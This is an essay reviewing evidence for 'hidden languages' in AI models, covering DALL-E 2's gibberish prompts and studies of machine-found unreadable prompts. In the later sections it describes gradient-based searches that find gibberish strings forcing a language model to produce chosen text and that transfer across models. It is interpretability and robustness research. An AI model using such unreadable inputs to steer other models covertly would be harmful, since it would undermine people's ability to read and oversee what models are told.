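The observer needs only a few new sentences to test the codebook, provided it is fixed before anyone tries them. Its length then no longer matters, because it cannot have been fitted to the results. On a random map, the chance of three correct predictions in a row would be one in a million.

A codebook that fails this test may still have order, since the observer may have divided the code into the wrong units. In the UniReps paper *Neural Babel*, one network described a selection of objects to another in a message of 12 numbers, and the second identified the objects with 99.56 percent accuracy. A third network, trained to translate the messages into short rules such as "red and circle", got the whole rule right only 38 percent of the time. Many of its errors were strings of words that did not form a rule. When it did produce a proper rule, that rule picked out the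 right objects in about 71 percent of cases.

### Searching until something fits

A long search can produce false patterns even if each test is fair. The best-known example is a 1994 study by Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg of words spelled out in the Hebrew text of Genesis by letters at equal distances, such as every tenth letter. They reported that the names of famous rabbis tended to lie close to the matching dates, although the rabbis lived long after the text was written. The Skeptic's *Are there hidden messages in the Bible?* gives their significance level as 0.00002, which means that chance would produce so strong a result about once in 50,000 attempts. The study appeared in *Statistical Science*, but the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999) later explained that the editors had presented it as a "challenging puzzle" and had not meant to endorse it.

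A figure of one in 50,000 is valid only if the researchers fixed a single test in advance. A rabbi can have several names and titles, and a date can take several forms, so anyone drawing up the list has many choices. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues argued that the result reflected such choices in the design of the experiment and the collection of the data. They did not find the effect in any of their new experiments. In *The Torah Codes*, Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay reported finding the same "code" in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

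Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, used another method to detect this kind of selection in a related list of the names of nations. They changed the list in many ways, and almost every change weakened the result. If somebody had drawn up the list without regard to the outcome, some changes should have strengthened it. They concluded that someone had tuned the original list to the text.

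Searching for hidden words offers at least as much freedom. Suppose an experimenter counts a string as a word for birds if it produces birds in three unrelated sentences. As before, assume a random map with 100 equally likely kinds of output. One string passes with probability (1/100)³, or one in a million, so a search through ten million strings should yield ten false words for birds. If the experimenter accepts any of the 100 meanings, the expected number is

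10,000,000 × 100 × (1/100)³ = 1,000

The experimenter would have a dictionary of a thousand words, each with a perfect record, from a model with no vocabulary at all.

Testing every entry in three *new* sentences would remove nearly all the false words. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing again, so the expected number of survivors is 0.001. Requiring words to pass in six sentences from the start would give the same figure. But choosing the right number of sentences requires knowing how many strings and meanings the search covered. That is hard to determine for automatic searches, because they use the model's responses to decide which strings to try next. Testing in new sentences works however the experimenter found the strings.

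Supporters can fairly say that this objection concerns method and does not count against hidden languages as such. Genesis is a fixed text, so nobody can check a prediction against a new chapter, but researchers can test a model on as many new prompts as they like. They can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, which would serve as a control, as *War and Peace* did for Genesis. If the search finds as many "words" there, the trained model's dictionary is probably a product of the search. Researchers can vary the list too, by replacing "birds" with "finches" or changing the rule for what counts as a bird picture, and see whether every change makes the dictionary worse.

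### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that some gibberish strings have repeatable effects. The dispute over stability is about how much those effects change from prompt to prompt. Benjamin Hilton's criticism of the bird phrase rested partly on how the pictures changed when he put gibberish into longer prompts. A critic takes such changes as evidence that the string was never a word, while a supporter can ask whether the effects of English words change any less in the same prompts.

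*Combination* matters more, because a random map produces isolated words much more easily than rules. Kaszyński's experiment suggests a test. Deleting one position in the networks' messages reduced accuracy on the property it stood for by about 15 percent and on the other property by less than 3 percent. If the words in a gibberish sentence combine in the same way, replacing one should change only the matching part of the picture. If the whole picture changes, the string works as a single label, like the messages for one to five dots.

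Supporters disagree about where the meanings in a hidden language would come from. They answer the no-reward objection by saying that order spreads from the inputs that training covered. But order that spreads from human language is inherited, so the more a supporter relies on this answer, the harder it is to claim that the hidden language is independent. An independent language would need another source, such as luck, which produces only small languages at a reasonable word length, or an unintended side effect of training that created new conventions.

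The remaining disagreement is about how much search a genuine language may require. A supporter who claims only that such languages exist can allow any amount, since a word that is hard to find is still real. A critic wants the language to predict more than the search alone could match by luck. Both sides can measure this in bits. Trying ten million strings and keeping the best amounts to about 23 bits, which is enough to get three outcomes right by luck when there are 100 kinds, but not four.

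## The dispute over DALL-E 2's hidden words

The 2022 argument over DALL-E 2 was the first public test of whether a model's gibberish had stable effects and could form sentences. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set the shutdown of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck confirms that the company removed both that day from its API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. Nobody can rerun the original prompts there, so the evidence consists of a few published pictures, some informal repetitions from the same period, and later experiments on other image generators.

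### From gibberish captions to prompts

DALL-E 2 was known to draw letters badly, so a request for a picture with writing in it often produced gibberish. Daras and Dimakis asked it for pictures containing writing about a chosen subject, with prompts such as "Two people talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They then copied the gibberish into a new prompt and looked for a consistent subject in the new pictures.

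The best-known examples came from a prompt about two farmers discussing vegetables. The resulting picture contained the word "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables when given back to DALL-E 2 as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Repeating the farmer prompt yielded "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. A picture of two whales talking about food contained a phrase that produced seafood.

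Transcribing the text required some judgment. The paper gives the whales' phrase as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", "or at least something close to that". The Daras and Dimakis web page has "Wa ch zod rea" and in one place spells the bird phrase "vesrreaitars". Small differences may matter, because The Conversation reported that removing single characters from gibberish words seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways.

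The pictures could also be interpreted loosely. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, and only "Vicootes" fits that subject. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the other phrase fits too, because the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. But farmers might equally discuss tractors, rain or the price of seed, and the more subjects that count as a match, the more likely a match is to occur by chance.

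Bach accepted that the bird phrase produced birds but called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. He said DALL-E 2 combined letter shapes into something a little like the requested text, producing different "secret words" every time. People who understand the word "vegetables" also use it when they write about vegetables. If "Vicootes" were DALL-E 2's word for vegetables, it should likewise have appeared again in other pictures of people discussing them. Daras and Dimakis report no such recurrence.

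They also acknowledged that some of the copied text gave random pictures and that finding a robust phrase took "a lot of experimentation". They did not say how many phrases they tried or, as *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* pointed out, how many pictures they made with the bird phrase. They conjectured that their phrases were adversarial examples for CLIP, meaning inputs that a model misreads in a way no person would. If so, the numbers that CLIP computes for the bird phrase would be close to its numbers for "bird", and the phrase could produce birds without belonging to any vocabulary.

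### Hilton's repetitions and the missing base rate

Daras and Dimakis also put the bird phrase into prompts that asked for different artistic styles. Some of the pictures showed flying insects, and the researchers described what stayed the same as "something that flies".

Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who challenged their claims online, had less success with the bug phrase. When he added "3D render" to it, DALL-E 2 produced undersea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Hilton's best guess was random chance, although he allowed that the bird phrase might look like a species' Latin name. Random chance fits the random-map view, while a resemblance to Latin names fits the inherited-structure view.

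The "3D render" result is evidence against the phrase being a stable word for bugs, but weaker evidence than it might seem. The phrase alone produced bugs only about half the time, so a set of four pictures would contain no bugs about one time in sixteen even if the style words had no effect. An English control would be a prompt such as "bugs, 3D render".

Daras answered on 3 June 2022 with new words that worked in about four of ten images. How impressive that is depends on the base rate, the share of pictures that would show the same subject anyway. Suppose one in twenty pictures made from gibberish shows a bird. If the ten pictures were independent, four or more would show a bird by chance only about once in a thousand trials, and Daras's figure would be impressive.

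Ten pictures made from one string are not independent draws. Suppose that every nonsense string tends to produce pictures of one particular subject, and that for one string in twenty the subject is birds. Anyone who tries twenty strings then has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bird string. Making a hundred pictures from that string would measure its tendency more precisely, but would not make the find any less likely to be luck. An experimenter would have to know what proportion of unrelated nonsense strings produce *any* single subject in four of ten pictures, and what proportion produce the subject the experimenter was hoping for.

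### What other gibberish produces

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tried something close to both comparisons, though she called her experiments "anything but systematic". The random string "wltlttf" gave clear pictures, although it came from an old, unrelated neural network that invented names for paint colours. Clear pictures therefore cannot show that a phrase belongs to a vocabulary of DALL-E 2's own. The result does lend some support to the more modest claim that strings have stable effects, since this string seemed to have one.

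Shane also used DALL-E 2's own gibberish as prompts. Three strings from a picture of Lucky Charms cereal marshmallows gave mostly food. "Te at Ecnge", from a picture of tea leaves, gave cups of tea, tea growing in the mountains and a stork. On another occasion, the messages in the tea leaves gave energy drinks or plates of food. A string from a list of common mammals gave food in bowls and grand architecture. Strings from a picture of a robot talking about language gave invertebrates and more food.

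So food turned up whether or not the original request involved food. This weakens two of the matches that Daras and Dimakis reported, because vegetables and seafood are both food. It also weakens Shane's own cereal result. If a third of all gibberish strings gave food, three strings in a row would do so by chance one time in 27. Shane still guessed that the gibberish was not random, partly because some of it contained garbled pieces of the requested words, such as "Te at" for "tea".

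*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) later documented similar behaviour in Midjourney, another commercial image generator. The researchers wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, garbled words, and words from Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts kept producing the same pictures, which the researchers call default images. They identified ten, including "Lady-Birdhead", a woman with a bird on her head, and birds were a common motif. DALL-E 2 may have had different defaults, but the Midjourney results show why a model might produce a bird in response to gibberish even if that particular string has no connection to birds.

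The researchers then grouped 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts, looking for similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. Just under 5 percent fell into such groups. The figure depends on the similarity thresholds they chose, and it covers short prompts of all kinds, so it is not a base rate for gibberish.

Default images kept their motifs when the researchers added phrases such as "in the style of cubism", so passing a style test does not by itself show that a string is a word. Many unrelated strings could pass with the same subject. To count as a word, a string needs an effect that other gibberish lacks. The Midjourney defaults were also less stable than they first appeared. When the researchers changed the random starting point, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs.

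Another weakness is that Daras and Dimakis do not describe having the pictures judged by people who did not know which subject to expect. Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, then showed 48 people the resulting picture next to the original wording. The participants rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 for a different picture made from exactly the prompt shown. The two pictures differed in other ways, so the small gap means little, but people who expect a raven can evidently be content with a picture made without the word.

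In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) measured how distinctive each string's pictures were, without using human judges. Fraser used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that also reads prompts through a version of CLIP, to make 16 pictures from each of 354 strings, then used CLIP to find each picture's closest match among all the others. A string's score is the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same string. If the matches were random, the average score would be about 0.3 percent.

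| Kind of string | Number of strings | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random consonants | 50 | 14% | 0% |
| Pronounceable random letters | 100 | 21% | 6% |
| Invented words with English sound clusters | 200 | 37% | 31% |
| Known words | 4 | 67% | 69% |

The known words were "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus", a nonsense word already famous for producing a consistent creature. They averaged well below 100 percent, so a gibberish word can be as distinctive as an English one without scoring 100 percent.

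On average, all three kinds of nonsense scored far higher than scattered pictures would. This counts against a version of the random-map view in which pictures from the same string have nothing in common, but not against the idea that each string gets its subject by chance. The effect was uneven. At least half of the consonant strings scored zero, while one of the fifty, "wtxmtb", scored 100 percent. Shane's "wltlttf" may have been a lucky pick of this kind. A string that produces a default image, the same picture many other strings produce, can also score low even if its own pictures look consistent, because their closest matches will often come from those other strings.

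### Words built from real words

Millière instead built gibberish whose meaning he could predict. His "macaronic" prompts join pieces of words for the same thing in several languages. For example, he combined parts of the words for "birds" in Italian (*uccelli*), French (*oiseaux*), German (*Vögel*) and Spanish (*pájaros*) to make "uccoisegeljaros", which produced birds in DALL-E 2. The cuts did not have to follow the boundaries between tokens, since two other splices of the same words, "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", worked just as well.

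Some of these words also worked in DALL-E mini, which has a different design, training set and tokenizer, but others failed. "Farpapmaripterling", built from words for butterfly in several languages, produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. "Maripofarterling", built from the same languages, produced butterflies in both. The bird word "voiscellpajaraux" and a similar word for lizard produced houses in DALL-E mini.

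Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have responded to the general appearance of the string, where DALL-E 2 responded to its pieces. The words look French, and so did the houses. General appearance also seems to be enough in his other examples. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" gave what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" gave what looked like an old Italian town. Neither kind of explanation accounts for the mushrooms. The explanation for the houses is reasonable, but it came after the result. If general appearance can explain every case where the pieces fail, the inherited-structure view becomes hard to refute.

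Single letters may carry some meaning too. Psychologists have found that most people asked to match the words "kiki" and "bouba" to a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky shape "kiki". In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested AI models for the same pattern. They made 648 nonsense words, half from letters that people associate with sharp shapes, such as k and t ("kitaki"), and half from letters associated with round ones, such as b and m ("bodubo"). They then used CLIP to compare the words, and pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them, with adjectives such as "spiky" and "plump". Both models showed the human pattern, though the researchers do not claim to know how the models learned it. An association with round shapes is much vaguer than a word for birds, but it suggests that a string can have a predictable effect without containing a recognisable piece of any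 word.

Fraser made a stronger claim for sounds. The 200 invented words in the table combine English sound clusters such as "cr-", as in "crush" and "crumble", with endings such as "-oid". Their average score was a little over half a standard deviation higher than that of pronounceable random letters, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of them scored 100 percent, but Fraser disqualified four of those because they already meant something. "Skogum", for example, produced images of forests, and *skog* is Swedish for "forest".

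The other three were "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", which Fraser presents as new visual concepts built from sound alone. But "crashax" and "broomix" contain "crash" and "broom", and Fraser had rejected "crashor" and "groomus" for containing "crash" and "groom". The same lists of beginnings and middles combine into "skunk", "sludge" and "drunk". Whole English words, rather than sound clusters, might therefore explain much of the difference in scores. "Snudgeoid" is the best of the three cases, although it ends like "android", so it is unsurprising that it produced robots.

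Millière chose the parts that make up his words, so their origin is clear. They show that a string most people cannot read can have a stable effect and still get its meaning entirely from human languages. The strangeness of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is therefore not evidence that DALL-E 2 invented it. His words do not prove that this phrase produces images of birds in the same way, and he wrote only that the tokens it shares with Latin names of bird families may be part of the explanation.

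### Judging the case by the five tests

The bird phrase gave more consistent results than the bug phrase when repeated. Vice reported that it always produced birds, though "always" is too strong because it also produced flying insects in the style test. The bug phrase produced bugs about half the time. When placed in other contexts, the bird phrase kept a broad version of its meaning, while the bug phrase lost its meaning at least once. Neither result came with the controls needed to interpret it, which were English words and unrelated gibberish in the same sentences.

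The evidence that the hidden phrases can be combined is one prompt, "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which gave birds eating bugs in some of the pictures. If the two phrases had their usual effects independently, bugs should have appeared in about half the pictures, so partial success is expected. But a bird that is eating will often have an insect in its beak anyway, so the bug phrase may have added nothing. Daras and Dimakis could have tested this by replacing the bug phrase with random letters, or by swapping the two phrases, because bugs eating birds are rare in photographs. They report neither test. The swapped prompt would also have needed an English version for comparison, since Bach doubted that DALL-E 2 could reliably represent such relations.

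Millière gives a better example, "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", which is meant to produce a picture of a butterfly landing on a firefighter. Few training pictures are likely to contain that pairing. He reports "some success" with such sentences but gives no counts. His sentences also use English grammar, as does the one about birds and bugs.

The two projects differ most on prediction. Daras and Dimakis had to search for every phrase, and knowing one gave them no way to work out the next. Millière's recipe starts with a subject, so the meaning of the new string is fixed before the model draws anything. He gives nine further examples, on subjects ranging from rabbits to exasperation, with sample pictures he did not hand-pick. He does not say how many splices he discarded, so the success rate is unknown. Still, the recipe is short and relies on ordinary dictionaries, which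 leaves much less room for the order to come from the observer.

Tests on newer models have not settled the dispute. A post on Weaviate's blog reports that the original trick worked on DALL-E 3, where "cagama gur gerano" produced a fantasy creature, but the post gives no counts and describes no control. The Midjourney study covered versions up to 6.1, and Fraser's 2026 experiment used a much older model. Neither study took gibberish from generated pictures and used it as a prompt. That test is now harder to interpret because some commercial systems rewrite a prompt before generating the picture, as Simonen and colleagues note. The rewriting model might therefore supply the meaning.

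Daras and Dimakis looked for misspelled words from other languages among their phrases and found none. That search could easily have missed a resemblance to the Latin names of bird families, which are not everyday words in any language. A direct test would have replaced "apo" and "plo" in the phrase that produced birds, while keeping the phrase's length and Latin look. If the new phrase had produced fewer birds, that would have suggested that those pieces carried the meaning. If the number had stayed the same, that would have pointed to the general look of the phrase or to something else in it. Researchers can still run this test on an open image generator if they first find a phrase that works as well on it.

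## Do machine-found prompts share words and rules?

People found the few gibberish phrases from DALL-E 2 by copying text out of pictures. With an open language model, researchers can search automatically for strings that make the model produce a chosen output. These machine-found prompts often look like gibberish too, and researchers can find enough of them, often hundreds, to check whether the same pieces recur with the same effect, as words do, or whether each string works only as a whole.

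### Searching for an unreadable twin

In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues looked for unreadable strings that could replace readable prompts. They had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 texts in response to each of 100 instructions. For each instruction, they then searched for a different string that would make the model as likely as possible to write the same texts.

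The aim is to make the whole distribution of continuations match. The measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

Here p* is the original prompt, p is the candidate, P(d | p) is the probability that the model writes the text d after p, and E is the average over texts that the model writes after p*. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every text the same probability. The first term does not depend on the candidate, so the search only has to maximize the sum of log P(d | p) over the 100 texts.

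One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4, shown the 100 texts and asked for a prompt that could have produced them, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a text typical of the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These ratios are for whole texts, in which small differences at many tokens multiply. GPT-4's question is a good paraphrase, but a prompt gets a lower divergence by making the exact wording of the answers more likely.

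Like most later studies, this one used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that starts from a string of fixed length. For each position, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how a different token would change the score, and lists promising replacements. It then runs the model on a random batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats, often hundreds of times.

How well a search does depends on its starting string. Searches that began with arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's suggestion on 54 percent of the instructions, while searches that began with that suggestion beat it on 92 percent. English words in a machine-found prompt can therefore be left over from the starting string. For example, the twin of "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI" contains "caused", which appears in GPT-4's version but not in the original.

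But the search can also recover words that were not in GPT-4's suggestion. The same twin contains "problem", which occurs only in the original. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "két ways", where *két* is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4 had suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which contains neither "two" nor "ways". These mixtures resemble the bird words that Millière spliced together from several languages. Such pieces are easy to pick out afterwards, so a few examples prove little, but they suggest where the meaning might come from.

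Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute the gibberish to the search objective. An ordinary search tries only to make the wanted answer likely and ignores how likely the prompt is as text. They therefore minimised −log P(a | q) − log P(q), where a is the answer and q is the prompt. They tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. Their method samples prompts in proportion to both probabilities, starting from a question written by a second model trained to generate questions from answers. It produced mostly readable questions, which made the answers slightly less likely than human questions did. The ordinary search made the answers more likely than human questions did, but its prompts were unreadable.

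So readable prompts exist, but the ordinary search misses them, presumably because far more of the strings that work are unreadable. When the search started from random tokens, the extra term alone did not fix this. For the answer "Roger Federer", one such search returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", which contains a garbled form of the answer. Because the search started from random tokens, that fragment cannot be left over from a readable starting prompt.

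### Why the strings work in other models

A string from a code private to one model should lose its effect in a model trained by someone else. Early evidence suggested that such prompts were not private to one model. *RLPrompt* (2022) reported that gibberish prompts learned with one language model also worked well in others, and took this as a sign that the models had "grasped shared structures for prompting".

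Melamed and colleagues tested for transfer, meaning that a string found with one model has the same effect on another. They gave 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to 14 models, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 on how well it answered the original instruction. Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 of the 100 twins, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Vicuna-7B itself got it on 71, so the twins worked about as well in Gemini Pro as in the model used to find them.

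These results are much easier to explain if the strings contain damaged human language than if they exploit accidents in Vicuna's weights, because any competent model can get some meaning from "aerate soil". An earlier finding, cited in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation: the machine-found prompts that transferred best contained a larger share of English words. A useful control would have been to give the 14 models only the English words from each twin.

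Twins from larger Pythia models worked well in smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. The searches on small models may therefore have found more strings that depend on those models' quirks. However, the Pythia family is a weak test of whether a code is private, because its developers trained all the models on the same data in the same order.

### What the searches can reach

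In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) set a stricter goal. They searched for 20-token strings that would make a model write a particular text word for word. For opening sentences from Wikipedia, the search succeeded on 66 percent of the targets with Vicuna-7B and 40 percent with LLaMA2-7B. For sentences from corporate emails, it succeeded on 35 and 20 percent. Success rates fell with length, from 91 and 71 percent for texts of up to ten tokens to below 20 and 10 percent for texts of more than 22.

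Collections of text with lower average perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, were also easier to reproduce, although the researchers found no clear trend among individual texts. The search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time when the targets were random tokens. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 percent.

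This pattern fits the earlier count of short prompts that force outputs, since a long or unexpected text takes more information to specify. Cherepanova and Zou explain the effect of length differently, suggesting that the later tokens of an answer depend more on what the model has just written than on the prompt. Neither explanation requires the prompts to contain words, since each prompt could be an arbitrary label for its target.

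However, the strings were slightly more predictable from one token to the next than random ones, although their perplexity was just as high. Cherepanova and Zou measured this predictability with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a token when the previous one is known. They report 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for machine-found prompts and 12.06 for natural ones, which puts the machine-found prompts about a fifth of the way from random to natural. This difference does not establish a rule of word order, because frequently repeated tokens also lower conditional entropy.

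Some tokens did recur. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although the target sentences never did. Prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". One prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, contained "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from its target, and prompts with more target tokens were not significantly more successful.

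"Wiki" is the best candidate here for a shared word, because separate searches found it for the same kind of text. But the models plainly inherited it from their training data, which almost certainly included many pages where "Wikipedia" appeared near sentences of this kind.

The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70 percent of the successful ones fail, and removing the punctuation made 97 percent fail. This seems to be evidence against the prompts containing words with their own meanings, but the test required the model to reproduce a text exactly, and an English prompt might also fail such a test.

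Comparisons with readable prompts give mixed results. When Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the readable prompt's effect changed more than its machine-found twin's in all 100 pairs for every Pythia model they tested. For Mistral-7B, the twin's effect changed more in about three-quarters of the pairs. If the twins followed a common rule for token order, the results should not depend so heavily on the model family. The researchers also replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. They had thought that a few recognisable words might produce the whole effect, but the replacements generally affected the twins more than the originals.

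### Different pathways inside the model

Two prompts can have the same effect but work differently inside a model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied this in two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place is on. One human-written template was "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the answer. A search for five-token templates found "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which goes between X and Y.

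In OPT-1.3b, machine-found templates gave the right answer 46.1 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for human-written ones. The researchers had discarded templates that did not exceed 10 percent accuracy, so the comparison covers templates that work rather than typical search results. The machine-found templates had an average perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human-written ones.

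Kervadec and colleagues then compared which units different prompts activated in the feed-forward layers, where a transformer processes each token separately. The types of prompt included human templates, machine-found tokens and optimised lists of numbers that match no tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The researchers concluded that the models had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language.

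This is the most encouraging result for the independent-language view, but a different pathway does not imply a different vocabulary. A prompt full of code fragments and stray punctuation might activate unusual units even if its meaning came entirely from two English words. A fairer comparison would add similar clutter to the human prompts. The overlap between prompt types also tended to be higher in the larger of the two models, so the pathways may converge as models grow.

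In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined 17 open models with up to three billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell unreadable twins from readable prompts using only a few of a model's internal values. In most layers, setting the most distinctive values to zero disturbed readable prompts about as much as their twins, so the twins did not depend especially on those values. In the last few layers, the predictions for each pair became much more similar again.

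The same study gives the most direct evidence on vocabulary. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its twins would not consist of fragments. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a 19-word list that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and includes "Tom". The final full stop had far more influence than any word in the list. Across the models, nouns and punctuation were prominent among the influential tokens, as in readable prompts.

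Natural languages use a few words very often and most words rarely. The twins spread their choices more evenly and relied on tokens that were rarer in the training text. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally common, the twins from Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the readable prompts scored 0.80. A hidden language with its own frequent grammatical words should have lowered the twins' score. A language with only rare content words could still score high, but it would need another way to mark grammar. These figures also cover only successful twins. For the story model, the researchers discarded twins with a divergence above 10, which left 2,043 of 5,000.

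### Duan's "unnatural languages"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for unreadable versions of short texts that both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate back into the original. They then asked other models readable questions about the unreadable text.

The first set of questions covered 100 invented facts, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", which no model could have known in advance. The second was 100 easy arithmetic problems. Five models not used in the search kept 82.0 percent of their original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6 percent on the arithmetic. Duan and colleagues concluded that the strings contain hidden features that many models can use.

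The search started from the words of the original text, shuffled and with exclamation marks inserted, rather than from random tokens, and this changes what these percentages mean. The researchers also tested this starting string.

| Version of the text | Accuracy on invented facts | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
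| Result of the search | 80% | 54% |

With the shuffled words alone, the five models kept about 55 percent of their accuracy on the facts and 30 percent on the arithmetic. The search added 26 or 27 percentage points on each set. That gain needs an explanation, but it is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Many of the original words remained in the final prompts. One problem began with "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unreadable version still contained the three numbers, "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and "arms", among code fragments and pieces of German. When Duan and colleagues removed the original tokens from both the starting string and the list of possible replacements, the results were much worse, as the inherited-structure view predicts.

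Duan and colleagues argue that the strings are more than keywords. They compared the strings with versions of the arithmetic problems cut to their most influential 30, 50 or 70 percent of tokens. Even with the 70 percent versions, the four models in this test solved only 12 to 25 percent of the problems, compared with 41 to 75 percent with the searched strings. But in the starfish example, the shortened text had lost the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem. The shuffled text is a fairer baseline because it keeps every word.

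The strings do not seem to be a private code shared by the two models that took part in the search. Those models solved only 31 percent of the unreadable arithmetic problems, while the other five averaged 54 percent and Llama-3-70B reached 75 percent. Part of the gap comes from the two models' weaker arithmetic, but they also kept a smaller share of their normal accuracy, about 42 percent. More capable models seem to read the strings better, as one would expect if the strings were damaged human text.

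### Taking the strings apart

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues studied what each token in a machine-found prompt contributes. They had a model continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for a ten-token string that reproduced each continuation exactly. They sorted the tokens in the successful strings into four kinds. Their main analysis covers 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B, and they found similar results for five other models.

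- The last token had the most influence and was almost never removable. It usually led naturally into the continuation. One string ended with "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."
- Removable tokens did nothing. The researchers could shorten 73.2 percent of the strings without changing the continuation, by an average of 2.6 tokens.
- Fillers had to be present, but many unrelated tokens could take their place.
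- Keywords accepted few substitutes, and these tended to have related meanings. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

To separate fillers from keywords, the researchers tried each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in every prompt position. About three-quarters of the prompt tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of easily replaced tokens accounts for most of the substitutes.

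This helps to explain why Melamed and colleagues found few tokens that they could safely replace. They tried only one replacement, the marker for an unknown token. A token labeled "filler" can't be replaced by just any other token, and it can have hundreds of substitutes that don't include that marker. Most substitutions in the larger test also strongly changed the continuation.

The strings showed faint signs of combination. In one, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The researchers collected the cases where a substitution changed just one word of the continuation, about 3 percent of the total. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59 percent of these cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48 percent. If the parts contributed their meanings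 reliably, the difference should be much larger. In the clearest examples, the meanings also come from English and ordinary geography.

The order of the tokens also mattered. Shuffling a string nearly always destroyed its effect, even when the last token stayed in place. In that case, the average overlap with the original continuation was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the order at least partly matched that of human text. When two neighbouring tokens also occurred next to each other in Pythia's training data, they were in their more common order 60.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

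As a control, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same tests to the original Wikipedia passages and found the same pattern. On average, they could delete 61 percent of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Shuffling disrupted the continuation just as much, with an overlap of 0.03 when the last token stayed in place. Much of what looks strange about machine-found prompts therefore comes from how these models process any text.

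### Whether both results can hold

The two studies selected their strings for different purposes. A string in Duan's experiment had to preserve a whole text, because the search rewarded accurate translation. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues needed a string only to trigger one continuation, averaging 8.4 tokens. Their strings had ten tokens, more than this required, so it is not surprising that some of the tokens were unnecessary.

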